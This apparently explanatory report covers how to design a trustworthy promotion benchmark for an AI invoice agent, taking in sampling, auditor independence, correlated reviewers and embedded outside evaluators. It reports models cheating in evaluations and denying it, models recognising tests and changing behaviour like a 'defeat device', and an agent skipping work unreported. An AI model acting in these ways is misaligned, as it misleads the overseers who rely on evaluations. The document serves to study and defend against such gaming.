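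CAISI also advises evaluators to state every rule they intend to enforce and no others. Its own instructions for one benchmark forbade models to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, even though its staff considered it reasonable to inspect the software's source code. When rules are unclear, the score partly measures how each model interprets them. Similarly, if the invoice company didn't say whether the agent may consult earlier payments to a supplier, someone would have to decide after the test whether doing so was cheating.

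The evaluator can't settle such cases by asking the agent. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked for cheating in its cyber evaluations attempted it at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore uses an automated monitor and manual review, and treats the detected rates as lower bounds.

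An evaluator can sometimes correct the task and run it again. Anthropic revised the scores of its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark for agents that search the web, after an improved check found 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent results. Anthropic removed the leaked answers and reran those questions, and the model still answered eight correctly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent results, the check found three more unintended solutions. Anthropic marked those wrong without rerunning them, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

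Both corrections lowered the score by three questions, or about a quarter of a point. If Anthropic had marked all 11 multi-agent solutions wrong, the score would have fallen by about 0.9 points. So few runs were affected that no way of scoring them would have changed the overall result much, unlike in METR's test.

### Agents that recognise a test

Some of this behaviour depends on the agent knowing that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's March 2026 analysis of the BrowseComp results as a case of a model exploiting that knowledge. Recognising a test can also distort results without any cheating, because the agent may work more carefully.

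Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, compares this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The cars' software detected laboratory tests and changed how the engine ran, so that emissions were much lower in the laboratory than on the road. Ferrara defines a defeat device in an AI system by three conditions. Some feature of the input distinguishes tests from real use, the system's behavior changes with that feature and nobody has declared the change, and the change makes the test result look better on the stated criterion. The definition doesn't require intent, and it excludes a system that does worse in live use only because the work there is harder.

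A random draw would not have exposed Volkswagen's software if the company's cars had all gone to the same laboratory. The draw makes the tested items representative, but it has no effect on how the system treats them. Let $s_i^{\text{test}}$ be the chance that the agent gets invoice $i$ right in a test and $s_i^{\text{use}}$ the chance that it gets the same invoice right in live use. For a random sample from $N$ invoices, the average error is

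$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(s_i^{\text{test}} - s_i^{\text{use}}\right)$$

The sample size doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the invoice agent rechecks its work whenever it recognises a test, which raises its success on hard invoices from 50% to 70%. It will get 91.6% right in the test and 87.6% in live use. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the 91.6%.

### How often models recognise tests

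Li and colleagues measured whether models can tell tests from real use when asked. They collected 413 records of evaluations and 333 of ordinary use, and asked 12 models short questions about where each record came from. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

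These scores have some bias. The records of ordinary use came from public sources and may differ from a developer's real traffic. The answers also depended on which model wrote the record. For example, every model rated records written by one Claude model as most like real use. A model could also answer dishonestly, and neither Li and colleagues nor earlier researchers have tested for that.

Counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning gives a much lower figure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead used models' internal activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, and could do so in every model tested. The models rarely mentioned being tested, although they tended to mention it more often as this internal separation became clearer. If an agent doesn't mention testing, that is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test.

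Recognition distorts a score only if it changes what the agent does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), published two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, tested this in an environment designed to tempt the model into taking a shortcut. The model took one in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

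The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment. It measured the effect of telling the model about a test, which may differ from the effect of the model recognizing one on its own. But it suggests a reason to doubt low cheating rates in obvious tests. Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of runs on peralice's wider set of tempting environments, the lowest rate of any model there, but it still took shortcuts on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring.

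Anthropic's own measurements also show increasing recognition of tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's finding that treating the situation as a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but without some of the safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

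cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how recognition changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. This matters because the effect could go either way. An agent may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A company can't correct a score for recognition without knowing the direction and size of the effect.

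### Tests built from real work

Tests are harder to recognize when they look like ordinary work. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They compared these simulations with real traffic and with traditional tests, using a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to judge whether each record came from an evaluation.

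The judge classified 98.9% to 100% of records from each type of traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seems to have based most of its decisions on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. For the simulations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. The same was true of how often the model's reasoning mentioned being tested or considered how its work would be overseen.

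*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes recognition caused by the task from recognition caused by the environment, which helps explain why real tasks are useful even when they don't eliminate suspicion. An invoice for €9,999.99 might look like a test wherever it appears. If such invoices are equally common in the test and in live use, the agent will be equally suspicious in both, and the test will still represent its normal behaviour. But the agent will see a database of just 20 suppliers only in the test. Drawing real tasks at random addresses suspicion caused by the task, but not suspicion caused by the environment.

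Williams and colleagues found that the environment was also the larger source of error in their forecasts. Before looking at the live results for GPT-5.4, they predicted how often it would misbehave in 20 ways. Across the releases they studied, the method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 84% of the cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. Its worst forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. Without the differences between the simulated and live environments, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

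Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their work depends on files and databases that change. Letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate tool replies in coding work. They then asked a second model to pick the real record from a pair containing one real and one simulated record. At first, it chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original record, the code as it was at the time, past tool replies and read-only network services. This is encouraging, but the agent might still be able to detect a simulation that the second model can't.

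Like any random sample, simulations can miss rare failures and go out of date. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has also begun building tests from its own internal records but doesn't intend to rely only on making tests realistic. The company's 2026 Risk Report says models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, and treats monitoring of models in live use as a separate source of evidence.

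The invoice company can avoid some of the difficulty by drawing its sample after the work is done. While a clerk still reviews every payment, the agent processes all the mail in its normal environment, and the evaluator then draws 300 finished invoices at random. The agent can't treat those invoices differently, because nobody has chosen them when it processes them. It could still become less careful once it notices that the clerk no longer reviews everything. To detect this, the company would have to keep checking random invoices after the promotion, without giving the agent any sign of which ones it checks.

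## Who has to be independent of the system

A person or program has to keep the list of invoices, draw the sample, decide the right answers and grade the agent's work. People who design these checks disagree about how separate that person or program must be from the agent.

Some think a fixed program is independent enough if the agent can't access it, as in Guo and colleagues' hidden audit of game-playing programs. Others want a separate organisation, because employees who want the agent promoted could change the program or the list of tasks. Under a stricter view, AI systems that write or grade the tests also must not share the agent's underlying model, because they would probably miss the same errors.

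Even with a fixed program, people in an accounts department still have to choose the invoices and write the grading rules. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which the tasks themselves caused trouble. Some benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates, so a self-improving system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after more rounds on a clean benchmark. Putting the grading program out of the system's reach would not have removed those tasks.

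### Three grades of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on three axes.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | The operator or provider that keeps the logs |
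| 2 | A separate organisation that the developer pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that invents records before signing them |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No learned component and no route to the data | Someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three axis scores, because a weakness on any one axis is enough to let someone get an undeserved pass. A regulator's auditor that uses the agent's own model and relies on the agent's own reports gets a 0. If the developer won't disclose which model it uses, the audit can score at most 1 for shared components.

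A fixed program can reach grade 3 on the shared-components axis because it contains no model. But if it reads invoices through the agent's own database connection, it inherits that connection's faults. The people who wrote the program may also share a misunderstanding with those who configured the agent. If both groups think a credit note increases the next payment, the program will approve every payment with that error.

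### Counting similar reviewers

A company might try to make up for shared models by adding more AI reviewers. Suppose each of $n$ reviewers misses an error with probability $p$, and the misses of any two have correlation $\rho$. The share of reviewers who miss it then has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

For independent reviewers the variance would be $p(1-p)$ divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

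$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Reviewers | Effective number at $\rho = 0.1$ | Effective number at $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 |

As $n$ grows, the result approaches $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of similar reviewers amounts to more than two independent ones.

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. Using models from different vendors may therefore add little independence. However, those judges scored generated text, and the correlation could differ when models audit an agent.

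The effective number describes how much averaging reduces noise, not how often every reviewer misses the same error. For two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors, the chance that both miss one is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) = 0.01 + 0.44 \times 0.09 \approx 4.9\%$$

compared with 1% if they were independent. The result for larger panels depends on why the misses coincide. If some errors fool every model of a similar kind, nine reviewers could still all miss about 4.6% of errors. If errors simply vary in difficulty, the figure could be 0.9%. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the study's calculations, pointed out that both explanations fit the same correlation between pairs. Distinguishing them would require results from panels of at least three.

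### Declared and measured values

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how well different audits of a purchasing agent would find faults that the agent had missed. They considered four kinds of fault, including a duplicate invoice with altered payee details and an operator rewriting the log. For each audit, the table gives the share of faults found and reported for the kind it handles worst.

| Auditor | Auditor's model | Records | Worst result |
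|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Same family as the agent's | Provider's logs | 0% |
| External firm | Same as the agent's | Tamper-evident | 8.9% |
| Internal team | Other vendors' models and a fixed program | Produced on secure hardware | 51.6% |
| External firm | Other vendors' models and a fixed program | Produced on secure hardware | 77.3% |

These figures come from a model, not from real audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose most of the inputs themselves, including a 10% miss rate and a 60% chance that an internal team reports a fault it finds. They also assumed that 90% of a same-model auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the agent. For auditors from different vendors they used 46%, which comes from the panel of nine judges.

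The internal team in the first row finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that the provider's logs can reveal. Plausible changes to two of the chosen inputs move that figure between 2.0% and 15.7%. The 0% in the table depends on the assumption that some faults leave no usable trace in logs that the operator can rewrite, but not on those inputs. With a less favourable assumption about the mix of models in the last row, 77.3% falls to 45.8%. The formula for the effective number of reviewers needs none of these inputs, but anyone applying it has to measure the correlation.

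In this model, using different AI models matters more than hiring an outside firm. That may be true for finding faults in records the auditor already has, but the model doesn't cover how tasks are chosen. An internal team could write an eligibility rule that excludes the invoices the agent gets wrong, and grading the rest with another vendor's model would not reveal those errors. The calculations also leave out false alarms and any faults that human auditors find on their own.

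Ghanem and Al-Bander also compared the lowest-grade rule with alternatives. Averaging the grades overstated the worst-case protection in 92% of the 64 possible combinations, while taking the lowest grade overstated it in 27%. Because audits with the same overall grade could differ widely, Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend publishing all three grades.

### What the evidence covers

None of the three grades shows whether the agent avoided part of its work. The record of 850 invoices from the first section could have valid signatures and come from secure hardware, yet contain no trace of the missing 150.

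Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require a separate statement of scope for every record that supports a conclusion. The statement must give the population the record came from, whether the observation finished, and what was excluded and why. They cite a company that monitored 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its readings might have been incomplete. For 74 of these, the reading stopped at exactly the program's size limit. A signature on such a reading would be valid, but it would cover only the part of the page that the program read.

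For the invoice agent, the statement would be "850 of 1,000 eligible invoices; the agent declined 150". Without this statement, the record could support a claim only about the 850. An outside party should be able to check the statement by rebuilding the list of exclusions from the full population.

### How much of a benchmark to reveal

An outside evaluator that controls the tasks can still influence the developer in unhelpful ways by announcing them. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Each knows about some of the tasks that matter to society, but not necessarily all of them. The developer may know about tasks the evaluator has never considered, but it doesn't know exactly which tasks the evaluator knows about.

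1. The evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a method for selecting tasks.
2. The developer chooses which model to build.
3. The evaluator selects the tasks and publishes the score.

The developer wants a high score, while the evaluator wants good performance on everything that matters. Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed, published set of tasks can't guarantee that broader performance if it leaves out anything that matters, because the developer has no reason to work on what was left out.

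Suppose there are five equally common kinds of invoice and the evaluator has tests for only three. The developer can build either of two versions.

| Version | Three kinds with tests | Two kinds without tests | All five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 95% | 50% | 77% |
| Generalist | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the evaluator publishes its three kinds, the developer builds the specialist. If the evaluator instead keeps the list private and scores one kind drawn from it at random, a developer that thinks all five kinds of invoice are equally likely expects 77% from the specialist and 90% from the generalist, so it builds the generalist. Keeping the list private therefore encourages work on the two kinds that the evaluator can't test.

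The result depends on what the developer believes. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society is at most

$$4B \times \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi)$$

where $\mu$ is how much each task really matters, $\tilde\pi$ is how likely the developer thinks each task is to appear, and $B$ is the largest difference in performance between any two models on one task. $\mathrm{TV}$ is the distance between two sets of probabilities, as in the limit on self-written tests. A developer who guesses that the evaluator knows only three kinds will still build the specialist.

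Repeated tests let the developer infer which kinds of task the evaluator uses. Suppose the developer starts as if it had already seen each kind once. After $m$ draws, all from the same three kinds, it puts the chance that the next draw is one of those three at $(3+m)/(5+m)$. The specialist becomes the better choice once this chance exceeds 8/9, which happens at the 14th draw. An evaluator that reveals one kind per round reaches that point in the 14th round, while one that reveals three per round reaches it in the fifth. Revealing fewer kinds per round delays this, but makes each round's score noisier.

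The evaluator can counter this by adding the kinds of task it has missed, for instance after users complain. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with tasks from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Without such corrections, the developer's choices drifted further from what society needed, and did so faster when the evaluator revealed more. With corrections, the drift peaked and then shrank. The worst combination was to publish everything and update rarely, which they say is how many benchmarks operate. No real developers took part, so the simulation tests the logic of the model, not how companies behave.

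For a promotion, the model supports publishing the eligibility rule and how tasks are drawn while keeping the drawn tasks private. It assumes the developer eventually sees every task used for scoring, so a company that releases only the promotion decision should leak less than in the model. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks are harder for the public to check. The evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing old tasks after replacing them, when they reveal less about the current test.

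### Who chooses the tasks now

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Later that month, major AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the accord encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". That wording doesn't specify who chooses the tests.

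Developers have started to define the work of outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI named four areas and seven principles for them, including time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

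METR has the most control over its tests. OpenAI chose its largest reinforcement learning run for METR to examine. Within that run, METR would "independently set assessment priorities" and design its own experiments, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that this arrangement is narrower than METR had proposed.

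Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on selected internal evaluations. Transluce can run some of its own tests on the available models, but it says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

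Anthropic gave six METR employees about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture.

| Outside party | What the developer decides | What the outside party can choose |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI | The training run and the limits of access | Priorities and experiments within that run |
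| Transluce at OpenAI | The models and internal evaluations available | Some of its own tests on those models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | The models, checkpoints and data available | Its own tests on four agreed questions |
| METR at Anthropic | Which information stays off limits | Reported terms cover access and publication, not task selection |

Some of these terms go beyond access, but none provides for a random draw from all the work a model does. Evaluators have had some control over tests before. OpenAI describes its earlier external testing as open-ended work in which outside teams "apply their own methods". An evaluator's own tests can reveal dangerous behaviour, but they don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

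None of these evaluators reaches grade 3 for control of the auditor on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, because the developers choose them. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

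### Objections about cost and secrecy

Outside evaluation takes time and money. The researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face had six days on site at OpenAI, and Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Adding more agents of the same kind would help little if their errors are correlated.

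Checking a promotion can take much less work than investigating a whole company. An outside accountant could grade a few hundred randomly drawn invoices without studying how the agent's model was trained. A fixed program could draw the invoices and check routine amounts, while the accountant checks the program's rules and judges disputed cases.

One objection to independent evaluators is that they may see or publish information that harms the company or the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's approach is to show evaluators the information and let them publish their conclusions. It can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction. Transluce and Apollo Research can likewise explain how restrictions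 affected their conclusions. However, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The ban on customer data matters more for task selection, because it prevents METR from drawing tasks directly from Anthropic's customer traffic. A developer could instead freeze a list of eligible conversations, let the evaluator supply the random seed, and hand over only the sampled conversations with personal details removed. Unlike the invoice company with its bank records, a chatbot developer may have no outside record to show whether the list is complete, so the evaluator would need enough access to the developer's systems to check how staff compiled it.

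## A promotion benchmark worked through from population to decision

The invoice company now wants to let a new version of its agent work without the clerk's review. The design below is an illustration, not an established standard. Its statistical limits come from the methods already described, but the sizes of the hard test sets and most of the pass marks are judgments that another company could make differently.

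Nobody will look at most invoices after the promotion, so the company has raised its required success rate from 90% to 95%. It accepts at most a 5% chance of promoting an agent whose success rate is below 95%. The task population is the 12,000 eligible invoices from last quarter.

### Fixing the tests before the results

1. The finance director writes the eligibility rule, the pass rules and a definition of *severe failure*: paying the wrong account, paying an invoice twice, or making a payment without authority.
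2. An auditor from outside the team that runs the agent freezes the list of 12,000 invoices after checking it against bank records.
3. The people who write the hard tests give them to the auditor, who keeps them sealed.
4. The developers hand over the agent, including its model, instructions, tools and memory. They can't change it afterwards.
5. The auditor draws invoices at random, using a seed from a public lottery.
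6. The agent processes every test in a copy of the accounts system that can't send payments.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends a similar set of fixed conditions. A new version of a model must pass all of them, which prevents a tired team from releasing it because the few results they happened to check look good.

| Part | Size | Who supplies it | When the auditor freezes it |
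|---|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | 300 invoices | The auditor | After the developers hand over the agent |
| Edge cases | 40 invoices | A senior clerk, from the written rules | Before the handover |
| Past failures | 30 failures, with two fresh siblings each | The auditor, from the failure log | Failures and templates before, sibling details after |
| Adversarial variants | 40 invoices, each altered in two ways | An outside tester | Types of alteration before, invoices after |
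| Changed environments | 50 invoices, each run in four environments | Staff who run the order database | Environments before, invoices after |

Each invoice has two altered versions, one that keeps the correct payment the same and one that changes it. The four environments are the normal system, one with slow connections, one with renamed data fields, and one that returns only half of each order record. In the last environment, the correct action is to pass the invoice to the clerk.

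The clerk's earlier decisions can't serve as the answer key, because the clerk saw an agent's output before making them. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. A second accountant therefore works out the correct payments without seeing what any version of the agent did.

Outside organisations could also supply sealed tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that the US standards institute, NIST, announced in July 2026. Researchers and other experts contribute datasets, and NIST tests models on them without giving developers access.

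The agent and its developers may nominate up to 20 extra tests, but they can't remove any. The auditor checks that each nominated test has a clear right answer. Passing a nominated test earns nothing, while a severe failure on one blocks the promotion, so easy nominations can't help the agent. The agent also has no incentive to nominate hard tests, so the company can't count on receiving useful ones. An agent that keeps only its successes in memory may have little to suggest anyway. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that such memories omit refusals, failures and corrections, and recommends checking a promotion against that missing evidence.

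### The problem with one pooled average

Suppose the agent gets the following results. The table leaves out the 30 original failures because the developers have already worked on them.

| Part | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | 294 of 300 | 98.0% |
| Edge cases | 38 of 40 | 95.0% |
| Fresh siblings of past failures | 54 of 60 | 90.0% |
| Adversarial variants | 68 of 80 | 85.0% |
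| Changed environments | 170 of 200 | 85.0% |
| All parts pooled | 624 of 680 | 91.8% |

The pooled 91.8% doesn't describe any work that the company does, and it would change with the mix of tasks even if the agent stayed the same. At the same success rates, it would be 93.7% with 600 random invoices instead of 300, or 90.2% with eight environments instead of four.

Pooling also lets good results in one part hide bad ones in another. A second agent might get only 270 of the 300 random invoices right but 194 of the 200 environment runs right. If its other results matched those in the table, it would also score 91.8%, even though it fails five times as often as the first agent on the company's ordinary work.

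Drug trials have a similar problem when they combine several outcomes, such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths, into one measure. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022), warns that a combined result can look favourable even when the drug makes the most important outcome worse. In their agent's evaluation, Ren and Ahn report each component separately, without a weighted total.

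### The success rate from the random tasks

The 300 random invoices support a claim about all 12,000, but the score on the 40 edge cases applies only to those 40. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and explains that the two need different calculations.

Under the exact bound, the agent can fail on at most eight of the 300 invoices. If its true success rate were exactly 95%, it would have a 3.4% chance of eight or fewer failures. Allowing nine failures would raise that chance to 6.5%, above the company's limit.

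| True success rate | Chance of at most 8 failures in 300 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3.4% |
| 96% | 15% |
| 97% | 45% |
| 98% | 85% |
| 99% | 99.6% |

The rule rejects more than half of agents with a true rate of 97%, although they meet the standard. To pass such an agent 80% of the time, the company would need about 650 random invoices. The company has to compare the cost of checking 350 more invoices with the cost of keeping the clerk's review for an agent that no longer needs it.

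The agent in the example fails on six invoices. Its observed success rate is 98.0% and its lower limit is about 96.1%, so it passes this part.

### Separate rules and severe failures

The company sets the pass marks for the other parts by judging how much each kind of failure matters. It doesn't use a formula, because nobody knows how often such cases occur in live use.

| Part | Pass rule | Result |
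|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | At most 8 failures in 300 | 6 failures |
| Edge cases | At most 2 failures in 40 | 2 failures |
| Fresh siblings | At most 6 failures in 60 | 6 failures |
| Adversarial variants | Both versions right for at least 30 of 40 invoices | 32 invoices |
| Changed environments | Right in all four for at least 35 of 50 invoices | 38 invoices |
| Severe failures in any part | None | 1 |

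The agent passes every part but makes one severe error. When the database returned half an order record, the agent sent a payment to a supplier's old bank account. The company therefore doesn't promote the agent.

Because this is a single failure in an artificial environment, the auditor should first confirm that the test was fair and that the database could plausibly fail in this way. If so, the failure shows that the agent can send money to the wrong place, and a high score elsewhere doesn't change that. The company could make the fault harmless, for example with a separate program that blocks payment whenever a record is incomplete, but it would then have to test the agent together with that program.

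A clean result would still show little about how rare severe failures are. Finding no severe failures in 300 random invoices supports only the claim that they affect less than 1% of invoices, which could still mean more than 100 a quarter. The hard tests may reveal some causes of such failures, but the company also has to limit the damage an undetected fault could do.

The 85% success rate in the changed environments applies only to those tests. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) states the same limit for its own experiments with changed computer systems.

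### Two hundred runs on 50 invoices

The environment rule counts invoices instead of runs because runs on the same invoice tend to succeed or fail together. The formula for the effective number of similar reviewers also works here. With $n$ tasks, $m$ runs of each and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs of the same task, it gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{200}{1+3\times 0.6} \approx 71$$

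*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses the same formula for repeated runs of AI coding tasks. More environments would add little, because the runs of each invoice are also limited to the equivalent of $1/\rho$ independent runs, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) showed for repeated AI ratings. For 50 invoices at a correlation of 0.6, the limit is 50/0.6, or about 83 independent runs.

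The assumed correlation of 0.6 is within the range researchers have measured. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question. They found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from documents. Over the GAIA range, the company's 200 runs would give as much information as 60 to 105 independent runs. Those experiments repeated each question under the same conditions, though. If different environments cause different invoices to fail, the correlation will be lower.

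Ignoring the correlation makes the result look too precise. For 170 successes in 200 runs, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points if all the runs are independent, but 4.2 points if they carry only as much information as 71 independent runs. The first confidence interval that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend assumes the runs are independent. Their later breakdown accounts for the correlation by separating variation between tasks from variation between runs.

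The mistake can also cause false alarms. Ren and Ahn randomly split their agent's users into two halves 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures, so any apparent difference was due to chance. Treating each turn in a conversation as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. Grouping the results by user and calibrating the thresholds reduced this to 4.5%.

For a fixed number of runs, testing more invoices gives a more precise average than running each one more times. The company still runs each of the 50 invoices in all four environments because it wants to see whether the agent fails on an invoice it normally handles correctly when the system changes. Using different invoices in each environment would make it harder to tell the effect of the environment from the difficulty of the invoices.

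### The cost of requiring every part to pass

Running several tests usually increases the chance of a false positive, but that happens when passing any one of them is enough. Here the agent must pass them all. If its true success rate is below 95%, then

$$P(\text{passes every part}) \le P(\text{passes the random part}) \le 5\%$$

so the extra parts can only lower the chance of promoting it.

They also reject good agents. If an agent passes each of the four hard parts 90% of the time, and the results are independent, it passes all four with probability

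$$0.9^4 \approx 66\%$$

An agent with a true success rate of 98% also has to pass the random part, which it does 85% of the time, so its overall chance is about 56%. To pass all four hard parts 90% of the time, it would need about a 97.4% chance on each. The results probably aren't fully independent, since an agent that misreads amounts could fail several parts for the same reason. If it passes each hard part 90% of the time, its chance of passing all four could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, depending on how the failures overlap.

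The company could compensate by loosening each test, but it would then pass more agents that miss one standard. An agent that just misses two independent standards has a 0.25% chance of passing both tests if each has a 5% error rate. Raising each error rate to 22% would bring that chance to 5%, but an agent that easily meets one standard and just misses the other would then pass 22% of the time. The FDA faces the same choice when a drug must work on two outcomes, and rejects even a small increase from 5% to 6% or 7%. It recommends larger trials instead, and advises against requiring more than two such outcomes unless they are clinically very important.

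The benefit of each extra part therefore has to outweigh its drawbacks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, comes closest to recommending the full mixture. It proposes checking an agent first on past failures, then on unusual and adversarial scenarios in a simulation, and finally on limited live traffic. The aim is to catch agents that do well on average but fail in rare, foreseeable conditions. None of the sources consulted compares promotion decisions based on such a mixture with those based on random sampling alone. It is therefore unknown how many harmful promotions the extra parts would prevent, or how many good agents they would reject for each one prevented.

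### Feedback, second attempts and used tasks

After the failed attempt, the developers need enough information to improve the agent. The auditor gives them all 300 random invoices with the results, because those invoices won't appear in another promotion test. The company reuses some of the hard parts, so the developers learn only whether the agent passed each hard part. They also receive the invoice that caused the severe failure, since they can't fix a dangerous fault without knowing what it is.

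The developers can test the agent on separate practice invoices as often as they like. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar arrangement for agents that rewrite AI training programs. The agents had four hours and unlimited access to a practice test that took little compute, but never saw results on the final measure. The researchers also ran each original program under the same conditions as its replacement. Of 290 attempts, 124 scored below the original, which shows why a proposed improvement needs this comparison.

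In *AI4AI-Bench*, most programs produced up to three versions of the resulting model, and only the best one counted. This is a reasonable way to compare a program with the original if the original is scored the same way. It is not a reasonable way to test whether a program meets a fixed standard, because each extra version is another chance to pass by luck.

Repeated attempts by one agent create the same problem, even with new invoices each time. An agent that is exactly 95% reliable has about a 16% chance of passing at least once in five attempts under the eight-failure rule. The company can avoid this by deciding in advance on stricter limits for later attempts.

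| Attempt | Failures allowed in 300 fresh invoices | Chance for a 95% agent | Chance for a 98% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3.4% | 85% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.2% | 44% |

The 95% agent's chances over all three attempts add up to 4.3%, which is within the 5% limit. If the developers want a better chance on the second attempt, they can pay for more than 300 invoices.

The agent runs each test once per attempt. If it normally retries failed database requests, it may do so during the test, under the same time and retry limits as in live use.

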